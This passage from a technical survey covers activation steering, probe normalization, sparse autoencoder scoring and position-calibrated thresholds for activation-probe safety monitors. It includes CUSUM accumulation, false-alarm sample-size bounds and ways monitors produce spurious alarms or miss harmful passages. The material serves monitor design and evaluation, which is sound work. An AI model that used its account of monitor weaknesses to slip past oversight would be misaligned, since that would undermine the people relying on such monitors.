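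Fixed-plane rotation seems to steer weakly in experiments not run by its inventors. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, report that it preserved Gemma-2-9B-it's general performance but succeeded in less than 10% of cases. Plain addition succeeded in 30–40% of cases, with a 10–20% drop in performance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to express emotions and scored the results from 0 to 100. The model scored 16.5 without steering, 18.1 with fixed-plane rotation and 58.6 with plain addition.

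Nguyen and colleagues blame the fixed plane, and the geometry supports this explanation. If only 20% of an activation's length lies in the plane, rotating that part cannot raise the concept score above 0.2. Vu and Nguyen rotate at every layer, which may let small effects add up.

The alternative that Nguyen and colleagues propose, COAST, keeps the norm and sets the concept score to a chosen value. Many activations satisfy both conditions, and COAST picks the x that minimizes

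(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a reference text. The formula penalizes movement along directions that the model uses heavily. If Σ treated all directions alike, the answer would be the spherical rule, which takes the shortest path. At the same success rate, COAST's accuracy on general tasks was up to 20% higher than plain addition's. If a developer computes Σ from unscaled activations, though, a few sinks can dominate it just as they dominate an average norm.

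### What happens when only the norm differs

Aparin and Gaintseva compared these rules in seven models, using the same steering vectors for each rule. They steered every token at the same depth where they had measured norms, and set target concept scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For rules that use a single strength for all tokens, they searched for the strength at which the *average* concept score met the target.

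They measured fluency by *perplexity* on short Wikipedia passages. For a text x_1, …, x_n,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva divide the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's. A ratio of 2 means steering halves the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual next tokens.

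Three comparisons separate the norm from the direction:

- Adding a fixed vector and then restoring the original norm gave nearly the same perplexity and task scores as adding the vector alone.
- Rotating every token by a fixed angle also preserves the norm, but at high strength its perplexity was far worse than that of addition with the norm restored.
- The additive and spherical target-score rules give every token the same direction and differ only in norm. At high targets, the spherical rule had much higher perplexity and lost more accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

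Preserving the norm therefore does not guarantee fluency. To measure the norm's effect directly, Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the spherical rule's result by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The first four columns of numbers are perplexity ratios, and the last is the gain on the steered task, such as the increase in the share of positive reviews, with the norm unchanged.

| Target concept score | Norm × 0.9 | Norm unchanged | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 | Task gain, in points |
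|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

Activation norm affects perplexity most at steering strengths too high to be useful. At a target of 0.7, a 20% longer activation lowered perplexity about 1.8-fold in all 70 test runs. But the steered model's perplexity is still 84 times the unsteered model's, which makes it useless for writing, and it does worse on the task than at a target of 0.3. At 0.3, where steering works and the text is still reasonably fluent, a 20% change in norm alters perplexity by about 1%.

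#### Why the norm might matter at all

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation of fixed length has less room for other information when the concept takes up much of it. At a target concept score of 0.7, the spherical rule leaves the rest of the activation at 71% of the original activation's length. Increasing the norm by 20% raises this to 86%. Starting from a concept score of 0, the additive rule keeps the rest at its full length and increases the norm by 40%.

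This difference doesn't affect the next step, because normalization makes its input the same in all three cases. The damage must come later, when layers add outputs of the usual size to a stream in which the remaining information has shrunk.

This explanation fits the results for the target-score rules but not the first comparison, where restoring the norm after a fixed addition made little difference even though it also shrinks the rest of the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva do not reconcile the two results.

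Sinks may partly explain why fixed-angle rotation did so badly, if the perplexity test steered the first token of each passage. Adding a fixed vector barely turns a sink, but rotating by a fixed angle turns it as far as any other token. Sinks cannot explain the gap between the two target-score rules, because both rules turn a sink equally.

Changing an activation's direction can raise perplexity even when its norm and concept score stay the same. Aparin and Gaintseva tilted the activations produced by the spherical rule by 0.2 radians (11 degrees) while holding both fixed, and perplexity rose by 22–23%. The increase was largest for tilts towards directions in which activations vary a lot. COAST also leaves the shortest path, but its route is designed to avoid those directions.

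### A 20-turn conversation with strength scaled to the norm

If differences in norm were the main reason steering goes wrong in long texts, scaling to each token's norm should prevent most of the damage. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* provides a hard test of this, although its purpose was to compare steering directions. It ran 30 conversations of 20 turns for each method on Qwen3-8B, with up to 300 tokens per reply. Each method was meant to make the model include a concept, such as islands or textures, in every reply. A second language model judged whether each reply contained the concept and whether it was fluent.

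The paper's method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), starts from the target concept's average activation minus the average over all concepts. It keeps only the part in directions where the target concept varies more than the others. Ordinary additive steering uses the plain difference of means. The table gives the share of replies that passed each test in the first three turns and in the last three.

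| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt, no steering | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

This experiment almost certainly scaled the steering strength to the norm of each steered token. The description of the test doesn't repeat this detail, but the paper's general method uses this scaling, and according to its appendix, CCS and difference-of-means steering use the same code to add the vector.

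Plain additive steering therefore deteriorated even though every token received the same relative strength. The way it failed is also evidence against rising norms as the cause. Rising norms would weaken the effect of a fixed vector and make the concept fade, but the concept appeared as often at the end as at the start. Instead, the model fell into repetition loops and its fluency collapsed.

The direction seems to matter more. In a separate test, 90% of the examples used to build the vector came from one topic. The unfiltered vector had a cosine of 0.849 with that topic's direction, and its steering score fell by 46%. With CCS, the cosine was 0.071 and the score fell by 12%.

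Strength may also have contributed. Each method's strength was chosen on the first turn, and a poor direction needs a higher strength. In single-turn tests on the same model, the difference of means worked best at 0.9 to 1.0 times the norm for four of the five concepts, and at 0.2 for the fifth. CCS needed only 0.5 to 0.7.

By the later turns, the model had written nearly all of its own text in the context under steering, so broken replies and altered keys and values could both have contributed to the loops. The experiment shows that scaling to the norm is not enough to keep steering stable, but it did not include a version with a fixed α, so it does not show whether scaling helps.

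### Unit-length inputs for probes

For a probe, the equivalent remedy is to divide each activation by its norm. The score becomes

w·h_t / r_t + b = ‖w‖ cos θ_t + b

Rescaling activations to unit norm prevents a sink's large norm from inflating its probe score. With ‖w‖ = 1 and b = 0, a sink of norm 5,000 whose cosine with w is 0.02 has a raw score of 100, while an ordinary token of norm 100 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 30. After rescaling, the scores are 0.02 and 0.3. The change should help most when a probe takes the highest token score, since a single sink could otherwise cause a false positive in any text.

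In the probe comparison mentioned earlier, Aparin and Gaintseva found that rescaling activations to length 1 barely changed accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 81.6% on raw activations, 81.1% on rescaled activations and 53.8% on the norm alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, including those with Gemma-2-9B-it, whose norms vary most, accuracy on raw and rescaled activations differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes on the norm alone scored between 45% and 58%.

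But these probes were trained and tested on the same kind of text, so the comparison measures only the drawbacks of rescaling. The benefit would appear when a threshold set at early positions has to work at late ones. No published study appears to have compared raw and rescaled probes in that setting.

#### Cosine-scored sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer evidence that raw scores can do more serious harm. A standard autoencoder scores each feature by the product w_i·h, as a linear probe does, and keeps only the highest-scoring features. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced this score with

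e^b ‖h‖^a cos(h, w_i) + b_i

where h is the activation after subtracting a learned centre, and a and b are learned as well. If a is 1, the score grows in proportion to the norm, as in the standard design. If a is 0, only the direction counts.

The exponent a was learned without constraints and settled near 0.26 when all features shared it. At that value, a token with 50 times the usual norm gets only 2.7 times the usual score for the same cosine, instead of 50 times. When each feature had its own exponent, the mean was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

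Naihin and Stambler trained both kinds of autoencoder on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. The two kinds reconstructed activations equally well but learned different features. To test whether single features match human concepts, Naihin and Stambler found the feature that best predicted the label in each of eight classification tasks. Average accuracy was 66.7% with the standard score, 80.8% with a shared exponent and 81.3% with separate exponents.

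Most of the standard autoencoder's features had no counterpart in the cosine version, and 86% of these unmatched features' activity was on the quarter of tokens with the largest activation norms. But the norm has little effect on the model's predictions. Swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the predictions 219 times as much as swapping their norms.

An existing autoencoder may benefit from the new score without retraining. When Naihin and Stambler kept the trained weights and changed only the score, accuracy on the classification tasks changed with it. The standard autoencoder must therefore have already contained many useful directions that its ranking hid.

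However, the standard score did 3.5 percentage points better than the cosine score on sentiment, and the cosine score lost its lead in deep layers of models that use the older LayerNorm. In Gemma-2-2B, the cosine score's gain was only 3.4 points. Cosine-scored autoencoders also reconstructed activations less well than standard ones when Naihin and Stambler randomly scaled activation norms by factors between 0.5 and 2 during training, so a change of norm in deployment could reduce the benefit. They sorted tokens by norm, not position, so their results do not show whether the features behave consistently through a long text.

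### Faults that rescaling leaves in place

Dividing an activation by its norm fully corrects one kind of shift, in which position multiplies the whole activation by some factor. Ordinary tokens rarely show this shift because their norms are nearly the same at every position measured so far. Dividing all their activations by about 100 rescales the probe's scores and threshold equally, so it doesn't change which activations score above the threshold.

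Dividing activations by their norm does not remove a positional offset. Suppose the norm is 100, the concept adds 30 to a probe's raw score, and the offset at late positions adds 5. After division, these become 0.30 and 0.05, so the offset is still a sixth as large as the concept's contribution.

Rescaling can even create a shift in probe scores that was absent from the raw scores. If an offset of length 50 at late positions is perpendicular to both w and the rest of the activation, it leaves the raw score unchanged but lengthens the activation from 100 to 112. The rescaled score of a token with the concept then falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

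Rescaling also does not restore variation that attention has averaged away, for the same reason that layer normalization repaired little in the tests by Li and colleagues.

The only steering rules that correct for an offset along v are those that set a concept score. They bring every token to the same cosine regardless of where it started, so they cancel real content as well as the offset.

Rescaling cannot correct for a change in the concept's direction. Rotation and target-score steering have the same weakness, because they aim precisely at a v that no longer points towards the concept.

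Rescaling a probe's inputs does not remove the effects of text length on aggregation, which happens after the probe has scored each token. In a long text, averaging still dilutes high scores from a few tokens, and taking the maximum still creates more chances of a false alarm.

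## Calibrating means and thresholds by position

If harmless text scores higher at token 50,000 than at token 500, a developer can measure the difference and subtract it. Calibration by position corrects the average and spread of a probe's scores in each part of a text, then sets the threshold on the corrected scores. Unlike rescaling, it can remove a positional offset, but only if the calibration texts resemble those the probe is later used on.

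### The procedure

1. Collect harmless texts of the lengths and kinds expected in deployment. Run them through the model with its deployed settings, record the probe's score for every token, and split the texts into three sets.
2. Divide the positions into groups. If each group ends about twice as far into the text as the one before, ten groups cover a million tokens: positions up to 2,047, then 2,048 to 4,095, then 4,096 to 8,191, and so on up to 1,048,575.
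3. On the first set, calculate the mean a_g and standard deviation s_g of the scores in each group g.
4. Standardize every new score: z_t = (score_t − a_g) / s_g.
5. On the second set, choose a threshold for z_t in each group that keeps false alarms within a chosen budget.
6. On the third set, check the false-alarm rate in each group and over whole texts. Then place harmful passages in each group and count how many the probe catches.

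Position ranges that double in length suit offsets that change quickly at first and slowly later. The offsets change fastest over the first few tokens, which may need groups of their own. Attention sinks can distort a_g and s_g, so it is safer to exclude them or use medians.

The precision of a_g depends mainly on the number of texts, because tokens from one text share a topic and style. With one score from each of 100 texts, the mean is uncertain by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If a threshold is meant to give 1% false alarms, an error of that size makes the actual rate 0.75% or 1.3%.

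The spread, s, is also worth estimating by position. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) reports that in detectors of AI-written text, the scores of neighbouring tokens differ most at the start of a text and then become more stable. A single s for all positions would clearly be wrong for those scores, although they don't come from activation probes.

Positions also need a consistent starting point. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that the marker before a model's reply takes several tokens in Llama's chat format and fewer in Gemma's, so "three tokens before the reply" refers to different kinds of token in the two models. A chatbot developer also has to choose between counting from the start of the conversation, which tracks positional offsets, and counting from the start of the reply, which tracks the stage an answer has reached.

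### Correcting the activation or the score

Instead of correcting the score, a developer could subtract the positional offset p_t from the activation before the probe reads it. For a linear probe, this gives

w·(h_t − p_t) + b = (w·h_t + b) − w·p_t

The last term is the average score at position t minus the average score over all positions. Subtracting it from the score therefore gives the same result as subtracting the whole vector from the activation. The estimation errors are also the same, because only the error along w affects the score. Correcting the score takes one number per group instead of the several thousand needed to correct the activation.

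The two corrections differ if the probe rescales its input or passes it through a small neural network. They also differ if the developer subtracts the offset before fitting the probe, which may change the fitted w. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) removed positional noise from image models' representations before training classifiers and found that accuracy hardly changed. However, its main test averaged over all the patches of each image, so the positional part was nearly the same for every image.

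If a developer corrects the activations, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a useful way to check the result, also from image models, by training a linear classifier to predict position from the corrected activations. If its accuracy is at chance, no linearly readable trace of position is left. The check has to use texts that were not used to compute the averages. On the original texts, subtraction makes the average activation identical at every position, so a linear classifier will always fail.

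Probes that average over a text need a correction at the level of the text. *SLAM* (2026), a method for watermarking AI-written text, averages the activations' projections onto a direction over T tokens and computes

z = (average projection − μ) / (σ/√T)

where μ and σ come from unmarked text. This adjusts for length but assumes the same μ at every position. A version calibrated by position would replace μ with the average of a_g over the positions in the text.

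### How many harmless texts a threshold needs

A limit on false alarms can apply to the share of harmless tokens that the probe flags or to the share of harmless texts in which it flags at least one token. The two differ greatly because every token is another chance for a false alarm. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculates that for answers of about 120 tokens, a 1% limit per text requires a limit of roughly 0.01% per token. The limit per text is usually the relevant one because a person reviews, or a system blocks, a whole request.

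Suppose a developer scores m harmless texts, gives each a single number such as its highest token score, and sets the threshold at the highest of these m numbers. The threshold is too low if more than 5% of future harmless texts would exceed it. That can happen only if all m calibration texts came from the lower-scoring 95%, which has a probability of at most

0.95^m

This is 5.1% for 58 texts and 4.8% for 59. As Gao points out, certifying any finite threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 independent harmless texts. In general, a rate α and an allowed error probability δ require

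m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

A 10% rate requires 29 texts, a 1% rate requires 299, and a 0.1% rate requires 2,995. In one benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% rate, so the rule fixed in advance set no threshold.

These are minimums. A threshold set at the highest of 59 scores flags only 1.7% of harmless texts on average, so it misses more harmful texts than the budget requires. With 93 texts, the developer can use the second-highest score with the same confidence.

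#### What ten position groups cost

A text of a million tokens covers all ten groups, so it can help calibrate every threshold, while a shorter text covers only some groups. The last column below shows the total if each text supplies scores for only one group.

| Guarantee | Texts in each group | Total if each text serves one group |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% false alarms in each group, with 95% confidence for each threshold | 59 | 590 |
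| The same, with 95% confidence that all ten thresholds hold | 104 | 1,040 |
| At most 5% false alarms over a whole text, with 95% confidence for each threshold | 598 | 5,980 |
| The same, with 95% confidence that all ten thresholds hold | 1,058 | 10,580 |

The first guarantee is weak because a harmless text that passes through ten groups has ten chances of a 5% false alarm, which gives a 40% chance of at least one if they are independent. In the lower two rows, each group is limited to a tenth of the allowed false-alarm rate to prevent this, and in the last row the allowed error probability is also divided by ten. Running 1,058 texts of a million tokens each means processing about a billion tokens.

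There is a cheaper design. The developer standardizes the scores by position as before, takes the highest standardized score in each text, and sets one threshold c on those maxima. In the original units, the threshold in group g is then

a_g + c s_g

which still varies with position. Because each text again contributes a single number, 59 texts are enough for the 5% guarantee over whole texts, besides those used to estimate a_g and s_g. Poor estimates of a_g and s_g make the probe less sensitive but do not invalidate the guarantee, because the second set of texts is scored with the same estimates.

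All these guarantees assume that future harmless texts come from the same distribution as the calibration texts. They don't hold for code repositories if the calibration texts were fifty-nine chat transcripts.

### Thresholds that vary with time in robot monitoring

The nearest worked-out example is *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), which monitors robots carrying out tasks such as stacking plates. A detector computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from the current camera images. Normal scores may differ between free movement, contact, grasping and placing, even in a successful run, so Liu and colleagues use successful runs to calibrate a threshold that varies over time.

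They try three ways of measuring time:

- *Absolute time* counts the scores since the start. Shorter calibration runs are padded with their last score.
- *Normalized time* is the fraction of the run completed, on a grid of 100 points.
- *Staged time* divides normalized time into ten equal stages, each with one threshold.

They combine each with two ways of setting thresholds. The *pointwise* method takes, say, the 95th percentile of the successful runs' scores separately at each time. This limits false alarms at any one moment but not over a run. The *functional* method first uses about 30% of the calibration runs to estimate a mean curve μ_j and a width m_j for each time j. For each remaining run it computes

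R = max over j of (s_j − μ_j) / m_j

and takes a high percentile q of these maxima. The threshold is μ_j + q m_j, the same design as the cheaper one above.

The table gives results for two robot-control models, OpenVLA and π₀. Accuracy averages the share of successful runs without a false alarm and the share of failures caught, where later alarms count for less. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. Alarm time is the average fraction of a failed run that passes before the alarm, with a missed failure counted as 1.

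| Time and method | OpenVLA, accuracy | OpenVLA, alarm time | π₀, accuracy | π₀, alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized, functional | 0.671 | 0.45 | 0.750 | 0.47 |
| Normalized, pointwise | 0.574 | 0.15 | 0.703 | 0.32 |
| Absolute, functional | 0.535 | 0.69 | 0.690 | 0.53 |
| Absolute, pointwise | 0.486 | 0.20 | 0.711 | 0.30 |
| Staged, functional | 0.495 | 0.98 | 0.633 | 0.70 |
| Staged, pointwise | 0.522 | 0.78 | 0.657 | 0.49 |

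Of the six methods, calibrating whole runs on normalized time works best for both models. Two of the others do worse on OpenVLA than a monitor that never raises an alarm. Dividing time into ten stages works less well than using 100 grid points on the same time scale, so the width of position groups in a language model would also need testing. The comparison doesn't include a constant threshold, so it doesn't show that varying the threshold helped.

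#### The unknown length of a response

Normalized time requires the final length of a run, which is unknown until the run ends. Liu and colleagues substitute the average length of the successful calibration runs, and keep using the last threshold when a run goes past that length. This is reasonable for a robot repeating one task, but much less so for a language model, whose answers may be anywhere from ten to ten thousand tokens long.

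Another option is to predict the response's length. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains linear probes on a model's activations to predict how many tokens of its response remain. If the prediction at position t is r̂_t, the fraction completed is about t/(t + r̂_t). A prediction made from the prompt alone can give only a typical length, because the same prompt produces responses of different lengths.

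Absolute position is the better scale for a positional offset because a token's activation does not depend on how much text follows it. Normalized time could help with differences in content, such as between the opening and the conclusion of an answer.

### A single threshold for the whole sequence

A constant threshold can also satisfy a false-alarm budget per text. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) run a monitor on complete calibration sequences and choose one threshold that keeps the share of safe sequences with any alarm below a set limit. This threshold accounts for the number of chances for a false alarm and any effect of position, if deployed sequences have the same lengths and drift as the calibration sequences.

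Schirmer and colleagues compared a single threshold for all steps with a method that fits a separate model of the scores at every step. The scores came not from activation probes but from a model trained to judge each step of a mathematical solution and from safety classifiers applied to harmful conversations. The single threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as a comparably strict version of the more complex method, and caught them earlier, about halfway through. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that scores may depend systematically on the step, and leave separate thresholds for future work.

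A constant threshold can keep false positives within the budget but may distribute them poorly across positions. Suppose a probe checks each text once early and once late. Harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1 at both positions and average 0 early and 1 late. Harmful passages score 3 higher than harmless ones at the same position. Both designs below flag 2% of harmless texts.

| | One threshold, 3.08 | Two thresholds, 2.33 and 3.33 |
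|---|---|---|
| False alarms, early | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| False alarms, late | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Harmful passages caught, early | 47% | 75% |
| Harmful passages caught, late | 82% | 75% |

The constant threshold makes the early check nearly useless, because the threshold has to be high enough for harmless scores at late positions. But this example assumes a shift of one standard deviation, whereas the longer contexts that Zhang, Shang and Li tested in Pythia-2.8B corresponded to a shift of only 0.07 standard deviations. At that size, separate thresholds would change the detection rates by about one percentage point, and errors in estimating the thresholds could easily cancel the gain.

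Some methods change the score as the text proceeds. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) uses a probe on hidden states to decide when a model can stop reasoning, and updates the probe's weights after each step if reasoning continues. It still uses one threshold, calibrated by running the full procedure, including the updates, on calibration prompts. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) avoids calibration data by accumulating evidence with an error guarantee that holds whenever the process stops. One reason it gives for avoiding calibration is that a calibrated threshold may no longer fit if the length of the reasoning changes.

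#### Accumulating evidence over tokens

A harmful passage usually lasts for many tokens, so a monitor can add up weak evidence. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)))

Here p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of the score x_t before and after the change the monitor is meant to detect. The sum rises while the evidence favours a change, resets to zero when it doesn't, and triggers an alarm when it reaches a level h.

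Itkin applies this to the first made-up claim in a model's answer, using features such as word statistics and the model's confidence. A recurrent network that learns to accumulate evidence detected the onset 11 to 13 tokens late, compared with 31 for a linear score applied to each token separately. These delays cover only the onsets that the detectors caught, fewer than a third of the total. Most of the gain came from scoring each token better rather than from accumulating evidence.

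A positional offset does more harm when a CUSUM monitor adds up scores across tokens. If the scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and an average of 0 before the change and 1 after it, a token with score x_t adds x_t − 0.5 to the sum. Harmless text therefore pulls the sum down by 0.5 per token on average. With an offset of 0.6 at late positions, the sum instead rises by 0.1 per token on average, so the monitor eventually raises an alarm on any harmless text that is long enough. An offset of 0.3 still makes false alarms much more frequent. By Itkin's approximation, the number of harmless tokens between false alarms grows as e^(ωh), and this offset reduces ω from 1 to 0.4. A CUSUM monitor therefore benefits more from standardizing scores by position than a monitor that judges each token separately.

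### Measurements on language-model probes

Nobody seems to have calibrated an activation probe by position and compared it with the same probe at a constant threshold. The closest direct evidence is in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an evaluation method called PREWARN. The paper studies responses from 8-billion-parameter Apertus and Llama models and Mistral-7B that fall into a repetition loop and continue until the token limit. Linear probes read the activations during generation, with a threshold that allows false alarms in 5% of responses without such a loop.

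They then counted flagged tokens in healthy responses by position, up to 4,096 tokens. At a fixed threshold, every probe's false-alarm rate per token rose with position.

The cause is less clear. A positional offset would have this effect, but the healthy responses still running at token 3,000 also differ from those that ended at token 300. They may answer harder questions or contain more enumeration. PREWARN also counts a response as healthy if it loops for a while and then stops by itself. The loops in the training data tended to start late, so the probes may have learned to use position as evidence of looping.

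On new responses to similar prompts, the false-alarm rates stayed between 4.5% and 5.6%, close to the 5% target. They fell below 1% on two sources of prompts left out of calibration, programming contests and medical questions. Changing the kind of text thus cut the rate by more than a factor of four, and calibrating by position would not necessarily have prevented that.

Other studies measure how well probes separate two groups at different positions, and their results show no common trend. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trains a classifier to identify which steering vector was active while a text was written. The classifier does little better than chance on the earliest tokens and much better on later ones. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) probes 200 reasoning traces at nine positions, and the AUROC stays between 0.561 and 0.615,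 peaking at token 50. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that wherever probes can detect a coming hallucination, they can do so before the first token of the answer. None of these results shows whether a threshold set at one position works at another.

### When position predicts the label

The main objection to calibrating by position is that position can carry information about the label. In the PREWARN data, every looping response runs to the token limit, while most healthy ones end earlier. De Negri and colleagues tested a rule that flags only the last token of a response that reaches the limit. The rule uses only length, yet its AUROC was 0.9990 for Apertus, 0.9988 for Llama and 0.9995 for Mistral, about the same as the probes. Even random alarms reached 0.88 to 0.90, because longer responses have more chances to set one off.

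The length rule is useless as a warning because it fires only after the loop has used up all the tokens. The probes on Apertus and Llama first fired before the loop in 58% to 72% of the looping responses they flagged, compared with 25% and 34% for random alarms, so they respond to more than length. But loops in these two models usually begin later than a typical healthy response ends, and De Negri and colleagues conclude that the probes may rely partly on position.

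Position also predicts other labels. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) tries to predict how an AI agent's actions depend on one another in simulated customer service. The agent usually finds the user, then finds the order, then changes the order, so five features describing position reach an AUROC of 0.792 without any activations. Adding activations from an untrained network lowered this to 0.738, while using the trained model's activations instead raised it to about 0.869. The trained model's activations therefore improve on position alone, but by far less than a comparison with chance (0.5) would suggest.

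#### What the correction removes

Standardizing by position preserves the ranking of tokens within each group and changes only comparisons between groups. If a probe scores late tokens higher merely because loops occur late, standardizing removes this shortcut.

The correction can also remove real signal, in at least three ways:

- If the calibration texts include harmful ones, their scores raise the average. With 20% harmful tokens in a late group, each scoring 3 higher, the correction subtracts 0.6 too much there.
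- Late harmless text may differ in content. If conclusions score higher than introductions for a reason relevant to the label, subtracting the difference discards that evidence.
- Position may be legitimate evidence. A response that is still running after most healthy ones have ended really is more likely to be in a loop.

The remedy for the first is to calibrate only on texts known to be harmless. For the third, the developer can remove the effect of position from the probe's score, then add back the evidence position gives about harm as a separate term. If harm occurs in 1% of early cases and 20% of late ones, its odds are about 25 times as high late in the text, so reaching the same final odds there takes only about a twenty-fifth as much evidence from the probe. The developer can update the separate term when circumstances change, for example when a new token limit breaks the link between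 length and looping.

#### Tests that separate shortcut from signal

To find out whether a trend in scores comes from position or content, a tester can place each harmless passage at early and late positions, after many different preceding texts, and compare its scores. If the moved passages' scores rise as much as those of natural late text, a positional offset or the longer context explains the trend, and subtracting the trend is safe. If they stay level, the trend comes from the content of late passages.

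A tester can measure how much a probe detects beyond position by comparing harmful and harmless tokens only within the same position group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a related control on probes that predict success from activations at different points in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, then trains new probes on the shuffled labels. This keeps each position's success rate but removes any other connection between activations and labels. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so these probes use far more information than position alone.

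Another option is to subtract from each component of the activations whatever prompt length predicts linearly. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts from a prompt's activations whether the model's program will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gives an AUROC of 0.657, but the correction lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.842. The probe may have been using length as a shortcut, or the correction may have removed real information about difficulty, since longer problems may be harder. Testing the corrected and uncorrected probes on easy and hard problems of equal length would help distinguish these explanations.

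Changing the threshold cannot fix a probe that separates harmful from harmless text poorly within a position group. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) gives an example involving typos rather than position. A few ordinary typos lowered a probe's detection rate at 1% false alarms from 97.4% to 85.4%, and resetting the threshold alone could not recover the loss. A probe with this problem at late positions needs either a different readout or training examples from long texts.
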